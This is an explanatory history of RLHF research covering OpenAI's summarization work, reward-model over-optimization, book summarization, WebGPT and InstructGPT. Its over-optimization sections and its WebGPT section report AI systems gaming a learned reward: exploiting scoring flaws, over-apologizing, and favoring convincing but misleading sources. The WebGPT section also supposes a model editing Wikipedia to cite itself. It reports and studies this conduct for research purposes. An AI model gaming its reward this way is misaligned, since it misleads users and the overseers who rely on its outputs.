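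OpenAI's next summarization project, in 2020, provides a partial test, because its researchers trained their labelers much more closely. On news, the labelers still preferred an article's first three sentences, rating them 6.23 out of 7 for quality, against 5.54 for the human-written summaries. Some of the gap came from length, and after adjusting for it, Stiennon and colleagues estimated 5.68 for the copied sentences. They then reread a sample of 143 judgments, including 20 in which the labeler had preferred the copied sentences by at least three points. In 13 of those 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, it included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable. Six of the eight authors from 2019 also worked on this paper, so much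 of the same group now agreed with the labelers on news.

The 2020 labelers rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts. This fits the idea that the 2019 labelers had been taking a shortcut, but the human-written summaries had also changed. In 2019, the summary of the post about Emma Blackery read "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a conscientious labeler could easily prefer four copied sentences to that. In 2020, the researchers removed very short summaries because they had found that these were usually bad, and kept only posts from forums that the general public could understand.

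The model's size also matters to the argument. GPT-2 could be trained to stop copying, since the version with supervised training before human feedback copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit. But that version was accurate on only 11 of the 30 posts. At this size, the researchers had a model that copied and a model that made things up, but none that paraphrased reliably. The supervised model had learned from far more than 60,000 human-written summaries and still got most Reddit posts wrong, so the problems are hard to attribute entirely to the labelers.

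The 2020 results suggest that the model didn't need to be much larger. With the new labels, a model of 1.3 billion parameters, about 1.7 times the size of the 2019 one, wrote Reddit summaries that labelers preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that appear in the same order in the source. It was 53% for this model and 46% for one with 6.7 billion parameters. On news, which neither had trained on, it was 65% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger. Both models used labels from the same project, so this difference is some evidence that size matters. Among models with supervised training alone, however, copying on Reddit stayed between 48% and 49% from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters.

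In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor, and that collecting labels while the policy trained had lowered that quality. More labels of the same kind didn't clearly help. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000, though differences between training runs could explain that. People who worked at OpenAI then have since put more emphasis on the models' limitations. Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, published a conversation in which one of its co-founders recalled that the whole reason for building larger language models was that the existing ones "weren't smart enough" for RLHF. That recollection came years later and concerned a whole research program, which included ideas as demanding as debate, so it is weak evidence about why one model copied sentences.

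There is good evidence that the labels didn't match what the researchers wanted, and equally good evidence that this GPT-2 couldn't paraphrase reliably with the training it got. The evidence doesn't show whether fixing only one of these problems would have been enough. In the 2020 project, OpenAI changed the labels and the model size together, along with the starting point for training and the choice of Reddit posts. Separating the two would require training the 2019 model on the 2020 labels, or a larger model on the 2019 labels, and neither paper reports doing so.

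## Summarizing Reddit posts, 2020

In September 2020, OpenAI published its second attempt at summarization, which succeeded. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and labelers preferred the results to summaries written by the original posters. The advantage remained after the researchers corrected for length, and the models also summarized news articles well without any training on news. This was the first clear success of RLHF on a language task with an obvious practical use.

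### What changed from 2019

The basic steps were the same as in 2019, but almost every part of the set-up was different.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | GPT-3 design, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point of the main policy | Base model | Model fine-tuned on human-written summaries |
| Policy and value function | One shared network | Two separate networks |
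| Human labels | 60,000 choices among four summaries | 64,832 choices between two summaries |
| Collection | Mostly while the policy trained | Large batches |

The researchers fine-tuned models with the same design as GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, on about 117,000 summaries of 24 to 48 tokens written by Reddit users. Both the policy and the reward model started from a fine-tuned model.

In 2019, the policy had shared a network with the value function, which predicts the expected score during PPO. Early in training, updates to the value function could therefore damage what the policy had learned from pretraining. Separate networks required more memory, but the policy earned clearly more reward with them in a direct test.

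The number of labels barely changed, and a choice among four summaries can carry twice as much information as a choice between two, so the improvement didn't come from collecting more labels. The labels may have been better, though, because the researchers monitored how often labelers agreed with them.

### Results on Reddit posts

In the main test, labelers chose between a model's summary and the one the poster had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times larger, trained only to imitate Reddit users' summaries, 43% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, the figure was about 70%.

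Some of this came from length, because the feedback models had learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit and labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted labelers' choices from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths, then set the lengths equal. The larger feedback model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

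Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the larger feedback model's summaries an overall score of 7 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries. The biggest improvement was in how much of the important information a summary covered.

In one randomly chosen post, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she has no shifts that week. The 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model's summary, which falsely stated that she had been "scheduled for the wrong week", received a 3. The summary from the feedback model of the same size was accurate and received a 5. Her own summary, which mentioned that her boss was intimidating, received a 6.

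Reddit users write these summaries casually, so beating them is a fairly modest standard. Still, the result is much more believable than the 96% win rate from 2019. In these evaluations, labelers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

### Transfer to news articles

The researchers trained on Reddit posts mainly because the start of a news article, copied word for word, is hard to beat as a summary. They then gave the Reddit-trained models news articles to summarize, with no further training.

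| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average quality, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Base model, 6.7 billion | 142 | 4.60 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 1.3 billion | 166 | 4.86 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| T5, a Google model fine-tuned on news, 11 billion | 316 | 5.92 |

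On news articles, the larger feedback model came close to a model of the same size trained on news, even though its summaries were little more than half as long. Among summaries of similar length, it nearly matched T5. Imitating Reddit summaries hadn't helped on news, since the supervised model scored slightly below the base model, although the base model had sample news summaries in its prompt. The human comparisons therefore seem to have taught the feedback model something about good summaries in general.

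The reward model also transferred to news articles, though the evidence is weaker. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched labelers' choices in 66.5% of news comparisons, almost as often as two labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). But always choosing the longer summary would have matched labelers' choices 62.4% of the time.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the reward model would gain more from extra comparisons or from extra parameters. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and measured how often each one predicted a labeler's choice on new pairs. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. At these rates, doubling the model's size improves accuracy about as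 much as tripling the number of comparisons.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues later repeated the project in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), using OpenAI's published comparisons and Pythia, a family of openly available models. Their reward models reached accuracies of 62.8% at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. Accuracy rose about 2 points with each doubling of model size, close to OpenAI's figure.

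A reward model can be accurate on ordinary pairs of summaries and still score others oddly, so the OpenAI researchers also tested theirs on edited summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. It did worse on edits that improved a summary by shortening it. People preferred the shorter version about 76% of the time, but the model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time.

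Another test used posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't usually ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of the human-written summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher 66% of the time, while the larger model did so only 25% of the time. The larger model did worse when the researchers compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice. It scored the repetition higher 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

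### Optimizing too far

Over-optimization had already appeared in the 2018 Atari experiments. Stiennon and colleagues measured it in language as follows:

1. They took an earlier version of the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and kept it fixed.
2. They trained several policies against it, each with a different KL penalty.
3. They used the reward model's scores to predict how often people would prefer each policy's summaries to the human-written ones.
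4. They asked labelers to make those comparisons and checked the predictions against the answers.

A little optimization against the reward model produced summaries that labelers liked more, as predicted. With further optimization, the predicted preference kept rising while labelers' actual preference fell. Eventually, higher reward model scores went with summaries that people liked less.

Lowering the penalty coefficient β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19. Over a 48-token summary, a divergence of 19 means that the policy made each token it chose about 1.5 times as likely, on average, as the supervised model did. The most extreme policy reached 250, or about 180 times as likely per token. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

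Seven of the eight published summaries from this policy end with a plea for help. About two-thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and many asked for advice. The policy probably exploited the same weakness that appeared in the "What should I do?" test, but to an extreme degree.

### Scaling laws for over-optimization

Tracing this curve in detail would have taken far more human judgments than OpenAI could afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the gold model's scores as the measure of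 true quality.

They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n needs no training of the policy, and its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 3.2 for n = 64. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

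Here α describes the policy's gain from early optimization, and β (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty) describes how quickly over-optimization reduces that gain. The second formula peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). For illustration, suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.2. The gain is then 0.92 at a KL divergence of 4, peaks at 1.48 at a divergence of 55, and returns to about zero at 400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

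Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could gain more before quality fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance, whatever their size. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion but gained less, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

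Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those in the comparisons, because random errors in the reward model can't explain it. If a score is true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally, then about half of any increase in the score is real, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. With unfamiliar outputs, quality can fall. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers long after the extra length stops helping.

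Replacing people with a model leaves out every case in which labelers choose something other than what the researchers want, and the gold model may share some of the smaller models' mistakes. Real over-optimization could therefore be worse than these curves show.

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the outputs, although another simple curve fits about equally well. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that scored apologies too highly, which led the policy to keep apologizing until training collapsed. A survey,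 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that over-optimization is consistent across methods and model sizes.

Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model reduces over-optimization. If each round behaves like the first, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final reward. In the example above, two rounds would raise the peak gain from 1.48 to about 2.5. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations with a gold model that over-optimization shrank with each round, but improvements began to level off after three.

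Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The idea is that optimization resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, so they limit how good a pick can be. Allowing more drift than the comparisons support adds nothing and risks over-optimization.

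Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Going from 60,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises the gain by only about 10% if it is proportional to √(log M), or about 21% if it is proportional to log M. These tests used best-of-n and a closely related method, with no human judges and no policy training, so the exact percentages may not apply to a project like OpenAI's. But the results agree with the 2020 finding that accuracy rises slowly with more comparisons.

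### Costs and the missing baseline

Training the larger policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of labeler hours. Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken almost two minutes, versus 3 to 5 seconds in the Atari project. Labor had been a small expense in that project, but now it limited which experiments the researchers could run.

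Stiennon and colleagues did not run the fairest test of the method. Their feedback models had learned from 64,832 human judgments that the supervised models were not trained on. A fair comparison would have used the same amount of labeler time to write good summaries, then fine-tuned a supervised model on them. They said this was prohibitively expensive.

In OpenAI's next summarization project, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers took about 6.5 minutes to read a passage and write a summary, and about 1.8 minutes per comparison when they made three comparisons for each passage. At that ratio, labelers could have written about 18,000 summaries in the time spent on 64,832 comparisons. The supervised models already had more than six times that number from Reddit, but trained labelers would probably have written better ones, and better examples might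 have helped a lot.

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) used the 2020 comparisons to test how to split a fixed budget between example answers and comparisons, in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With fewer than 1,000 items, examples alone worked best. With larger budgets, spending most of the money on comparisons worked better. On summarization, a budget of 5,000 items with a quarter spent on examples did as well as one of 20,000 with three-quarters spent on examples.

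This supports OpenAI's choice of comparisons, but it doesn't replace the missing baseline. The experiments again used Reddit users' summaries as examples, trained with direct preference optimization instead of PPO, and had GPT-4o judge the results. The main experiments also assumed that an example and a comparison cost the same, which if anything favored the examples.

### Model size, labels and method

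Comparisons within the 2020 project only partly show how much of the improvement over 2019 came from model size, labels or method. Size alone wasn't enough, since the supervised model with 13 billion parameters, trained only to imitate summaries, lost to the posters' own summaries more often than it won. Among the models trained with feedback, the larger policy did better, but it also had a larger reward model, so its extra wins could have come from the size of either.

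The reproduction by Huang and colleagues comes closest to a test of model size alone, because it used the same comparisons and training settings for every size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, results improved with size, and the largest model's summaries beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the four runs with 1 billion parameters over-optimized badly, producing sentences without spaces and winning less than 20% of the time.

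A model with 1 billion parameters is only slightly larger than the GPT-2 of 2019, so these failures suggest that better labels might not have been enough for the earlier project to succeed. This is uncertain, because Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, and a smaller model might have needed a different one. Their models also mostly chose tokens that the base model already ranked first, which Huang and colleagues took as a sign that the ability to summarize comes mostly from pretraining.

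The labels are harder to assess. Closer training of labelers very likely helped, since a researcher and a labeler had often disagreed in 2019 about which summary was best. But the stricter choice of posts and summaries also made judging easier. Every remaining post was at most 512 tokens long, and a labeler could read all of it before choosing.

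## Summarizing books and answering questions from the web, 2021

In 2021, OpenAI applied RLHF to two tasks whose outputs take people much longer to judge than a summary of a Reddit post. In September it published a system that summarizes whole books, and in December one that answers questions using a web browser. Both projects used GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as the largest policy from 2020. Labelers in both projects needed a way to give useful judgments without reading an entire novel or researching every claim.

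### Breaking a book into passages

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of whether people can supervise models on tasks that they can't easily evaluate. OpenAI chose books because judging a summary of one is hard. Labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. Whole books were also too long for GPT-3, which could process only 2,048 tokens at once.

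*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* describes a way to summarize a book in stages. A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly 200 for an average book. The model summarized each passage, then combined these summaries 10 to 13 at a time, which left about 20 longer-range summaries. It combined those in groups of up to eight, and one more step usually produced a summary of the whole book. A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense alone, so the model also saw as many of its earlier summaries from the same level as would fit in its input.

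Labelers worked on one step at a time. They wrote example summaries for supervised fine-tuning, then compared pairs of summaries from the current best policy. Training otherwise followed the 2020 method, repeated over many rounds. To avoid the bias toward long summaries seen in 2020, the researchers told labelers to judge how good each summary was for its length.

At the upper levels, labelers judged a summary only against the summaries it was based on. This saved them from reading the book but hid earlier mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model saw only the passage and described a marriage proposal, which a labeler at the next level up would have had no reason to doubt.

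Training started with passages from the opening of each book, because later summaries depended on earlier ones. The researchers then added the first combined summary, and finally the rest of the book. They restarted each round of reinforcement learning from the latest supervised model, because policies already trained this way wrote with too little variety. At one point, the model strongly favored summaries that began by saying a character "reflects".

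### Ratings of whole-book summaries

GPT-3 had already learned about well-known books in pretraining, so they would have made a poor test. On a standard set of questions about books and film scripts, it matched or beat the best published results on most measures without being given the texts or any summaries. The researchers therefore used 40 of the most popular books published in 2020, which were too new to be in the training data. Two labelers read each book and wrote their own summaries, then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

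Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which was about average for a human-written summary, and just over 15% received a 5. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5% is only about six summaries. On average, the model did much worse than people. Its summaries often read like lists of events, and it mixed up characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out that he became president.

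The 175-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback still clearly beat the supervised model of the same size, while the gain at 6 billion parameters was smaller. But comparisons from the upper levels added little. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

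The researchers found that labelers agreed less often when the summaries they read were incoherent, so comparisons at the upper levels may have been too noisy to help. They also couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck in the final run. Whatever the reason, most of what the model learned about summarizing a 100,000-word book seems to have come from judgments on the first few thousand words.

### Comparisons against written examples

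The book project also tested whether labelers' time was better spent writing summaries or comparing them, which the 2020 work had not done. The researchers had the same trained labelers do both tasks, using opening passages and a model of 6 billion parameters.

A policy trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as a supervised model trained on 10,000 written summaries. At 6.5 minutes per summary and 1.8 minutes per comparison, the policy's training data took about 690 hours of labor, and the supervised model's took about 1,080. With 10,000 of each, the policy clearly beat a supervised model trained on 20,000 summaries, and its data took about 1,380 hours instead of 2,170.

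This experiment is better evidence for comparisons than the later budget experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, because it used PPO, human judges and examples from trained writers. However, it covers only short passages and one model size. It also suggests that comparisons help most once the model already writes fairly well, since their advantage per label appeared only with the larger amounts of data.

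### A web browser for a language model

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A typical question was why society considers certain words bad. The answers were a paragraph or longer, and checking one could require expert knowledge.

The model used a text-only browser. At each step, it received the question, a record of its past actions and part of the current page, then issued a command such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The quote command saved the passage along with the page's title and domain. The model had no other memory between steps. When it finished browsing or reached its limit of up to 100 actions, it received the question and the saved quotes and wrote an answer that cited them. The researchers removed Reddit and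 Quora from the search results to keep it from copying answers from those sites.

A base model isn't trained to use the browser's commands, so the researchers began with human demonstrations. They collected 6,209, which took about 15 minutes each. Labelers answered questions using a graphical version of the same browser, and the model learned to imitate their commands.

It then collected 21,548 comparisons, each taking about 10 minutes. In the full procedure, labelers rated the trustworthiness of the sources, marked how well the quotes supported each claim and scored the answers on several criteria before making an overall choice. For most of the project, they could skip the steps before the final choice 90% of the time. Only the final choice went into training. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve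 its accuracy.

The quotes made these judgments manageable, because labelers only had to check whether a claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable source among the quotes, not whether it was true. Two labelers agreed 73% of the time, about as often as on Reddit summaries in 2020, even though the answers were much harder to check. The 73% figure counts cases where one labeler called a tie and the other chose an answer as half an agreement, so the two rates may not be strictly comparable.

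Judging support instead of truth also has a drawback, because it rewards a model for finding sources that convince labelers, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. OpenAI reported early signs of this in its announcement of WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues also considered what might happen if the browser let the model fill in forms. The model could then edit a Wikipedia article and quote its own edit, and reinforcement learning would probably encourage this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. The actual browser only let the model run searches and follow existing links.

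### How the answers compared with people's

The best system used best-of-n sampling, choosing among 64 answers to each question from the supervised 175-billion-parameter model. Labelers preferred its answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Imitation alone would not normally be expected to exceed 50%, so the feedback probably raised the rate above that level, although the system also had 64 attempts at each question and the demonstrator had only one.

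Contractors preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers hired new contractors, gave them brief instructions and removed the citations from the model's answers. They considered the result less meaningful than the 56% because contractors couldn't easily check facts without sources, the model's style differed from that of Reddit users, and many questions on the forum had received only a few low-effort answers.

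The system did less well on unfamiliar questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether people who dream of doing something and make a wish will succeed, the system answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

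### Picking the best of 64 answers

Reinforcement learning helped less than choosing the best of many answers. Labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the supervised model 68% of the time, but preferred answers from the PPO policy to those single answers 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to gaps of about 0.75 and 0.32, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much. Applying best-of-n to the PPO policy gave little further benefit.

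Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Browsing is unpredictable, and a system with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and then choose with hindsight. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from supervised and best-of-n models, so its scores may have been less reliable for the PPO policy's answers. The PPO policy had also drifted further from the supervised model, with a KL divergence of about 12 when training stopped, compared with about 3.2 for best-of-64. Finally, careful tuning of the supervised model had already closed much of the gap the researchers first saw between it and the PPO policy.

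Best-of-64 isn't necessarily the better choice for a product, because it requires 64 browsing sessions for every question. PPO needs only one, since its extra computation happens during training. The researchers found PPO useful mainly when less computation was available for each answer.

In 2020, doubling the reward model's size had improved its accuracy more than doubling the number of comparisons did. For WebGPT, doubling the comparisons added about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the model's size added only about 0.4. The trend for size was noisy, and the tasks were different. But the WebGPT models ranged up to 175 billion parameters, so one plausible explanation is that adding labels helped more than adding parameters once the models were large. Doubling the 16,000 comparisons used for training would have taken roughly another 2,700 hours.

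### From seconds to minutes per judgment

Each comparison took far longer than in the Atari project, in which Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of 1 to 2 seconds.

| Project | Largest policy | Human labels | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games, 2017 | Small network with no pretraining | 5,500 comparisons per game | 3 to 5 seconds |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 6.7 billion parameters | 64,832 comparisons | Roughly 2 minutes or more |
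| Books, 2021 | 175 billion parameters | About 100,000 written summaries and comparisons | About 2 to 5 minutes |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 175 billion parameters | 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons | About 10 minutes |

The 2020 figure is estimated from the thousands of hours that Stiennon and colleagues reported. The low end of the range for books is the average for passages. A set of three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes.

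A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, 150 times as long as the four seconds for an Atari comparison. The 21,548 comparisons took about 3,600 hours and the demonstrations about 1,550, for a total of about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. To avoid wasting any of this work, the researchers also trained the reward model on comparisons they had collected to test different versions of the system.

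Both projects would have needed far more labor without their shortcuts. The researchers on the book project estimated that if labelers had read whole books, the time spent on 100,000 labels would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books. But the shortcuts were specific to their tasks, and a general assistant also gets requests that can't be split into passages or checked against quotes.

### Toward a chat assistant

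WebGPT answered one question at a time, and users couldn't reply. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, led the project with three colleagues. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he told Patel that the single-question format was an obvious limitation, since people want to ask follow-up questions and the model should sometimes ask what the user meant. He said it was clear after the first version that the next should be conversational, and that successor became a chat assistant.

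Schulman also recalled that GPT-2 hadn't fully convinced him that language models would be so important. He and his team switched to working on them only after GPT-3. By the end of 2021, they had interfaces for collecting demonstrations and comparisons, trained labelers, and code that could run PPO on a model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI said it trained WebGPT with the same general methods it had used before, so the new elements were mainly the browser and the quotes.

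Hilton, another of the project's leaders, described a much more general system in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). This assistant would exchange text messages with users and attempt any reasonable text-based task, while rarely making false claims it could have avoided. He expected building it to take a lot of work but no fundamental insights. He thought it could be enough to combine future pretrained models and WebGPT's methods with some form of debate and training on questions chosen to make the model fail.

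## InstructGPT, 2021 to early 2022

OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT for almost anything people might ask a language model to write, rather than for a single task such as summarizing. It was also the first time OpenAI had used its alignment research in a product. In January 2021, months before publishing the book and web-browsing projects, OpenAI released an early version, trained only on example answers, through its API, the paid service that gave developers access to its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a post dated January 27, announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on the API. OpenAI put the research paper on its website the same day, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), and published it more widely in March.

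### Why GPT-3 was awkward to use

Like other base models, GPT-3 continued text, even when the text was a request. In an example from OpenAI's post, the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 produced four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote a simple sentence about people going to the moon and sending back pictures.

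Users got around this by writing the start of a document that would likely continue with the answer they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues give fictional examples modeled on real use. In one, a user who wants baby names types a heading and the first two names of a numbered list. In another, a user who wants a passage simplified writes that their second grader asked what it meant, pastes it in, and adds a line introducing a plain-language version. Users also commonly wrote few-shot prompts, which give the model several worked examples of a task before the new case.

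Small changes in a prompt's wording could matter a lot. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020) compared four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, all with the same invented title and author. The quality varied widely, and 4 of 24 attempts produced something other than a story, such as a copyright notice.

### Customers as a source of prompts

To train a model to follow instructions, the researchers needed examples of the instructions people would give it. Customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3, presumably because it didn't follow them reliably, so labelers wrote the first prompts. Some were tasks the labelers chose, and some included worked examples. Others were based on uses people had described when applying for access to the API.

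OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on labelers' answers to these prompts and released the resulting model as a beta test. Because this model accepted instructions, customers began sending them, and the researchers used these instructions to train later models.

The researchers took prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on what they typed. They limited each customer to about 200 prompts and removed near-duplicates and personal information. They put no customer's prompts in both the training data and the test set.

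| Training set | Prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Customers supplied only 11% of the prompts for demonstrations but 80% of those for comparisons. The labeler-written demonstrations were less varied than their number suggests, because when a labeler wrote one instruction with several examples, the researchers turned it into several training items by changing which examples appeared in the prompt. Most answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 39 for customers'.

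About 57% of the API prompts asked the model to generate text or brainstorm. Only 4% asked for a summary, the task OpenAI had focused on in most of its earlier RLHF work with language. These proportions describe OpenAI's early customers and may not hold for other users. For most of the project, customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, so they were more likely to be people in the company's networks.

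### The three training stages

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-3 for 16 passes over the demonstrations, which came from a team of about 40 contractors. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting answers it hadn't seen, which is normally a sign to stop. But labelers gave higher ratings to models trained for longer, so the researchers continued and used the reward model to choose the final version.

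For the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties. The 2020 summarization project had 64,832 pairs.

These pairs contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orderings, so a ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent comparisons could carry 36 bits.

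The overlap also caused a problem in training. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each output could appear in as many as eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together:

loss for one prompt = average over its pairs of −log P(higher-ranked output preferred)

If three outputs score 2, 1 and 0, and the labeler ranked them in that order, the losses for the three pairs are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.13, which average 0.25. Averaging gives a ranking of nine outputs the same weight as a ranking of four. It also saves computation, since the network scores each output once instead of once for every pair that includes it.

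OpenAI trained policies of every size with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter one could predict labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable and using it would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In early experiments, the smaller reward model produced equally good policies.

In the third stage, the policy wrote 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt, and PPO trained it on the reward model's scores. For the final models, the researchers added a second term to the penalized reward:

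objective = average of [r − β log(π/ρ)] + γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

The first term is the usual reward minus a KL penalty, with β set to 0.02. The second increases when the policy gives higher probability to text from GPT-3's original training data. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pieces of pretraining text for every answer. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with both terms.

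### What labelers preferred

In the main test, labelers judged answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points.

To give GPT-3 a better chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a few-shot prefix that would get it to follow instructions, and they used the one the reward model scored highest. GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time with this prefix, compared with 85% without it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those rates correspond to gaps of 0.90 and 1.73 between the two models, so the prefix closed about half the gap.

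On tasks such as summarization, where answers should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models also made something up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%). Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the models had not simply learned the original labelers' tastes.

### Training on academic tasks instead

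FLAN and T0, two collections published in 2021, offered a cheaper way to teach a model to follow instructions. They combined existing academic datasets, for tasks such as classification and question answering, with written instructions. The datasets already contained the answers, so nobody had to pay labelers to write them.

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on the FLAN and T0 collections and used their reward model to select the best version of each model. Each selected version had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of demonstrations used for InstructGPT. Labelers rated these models about as highly as GPT-3 with a good prefix. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

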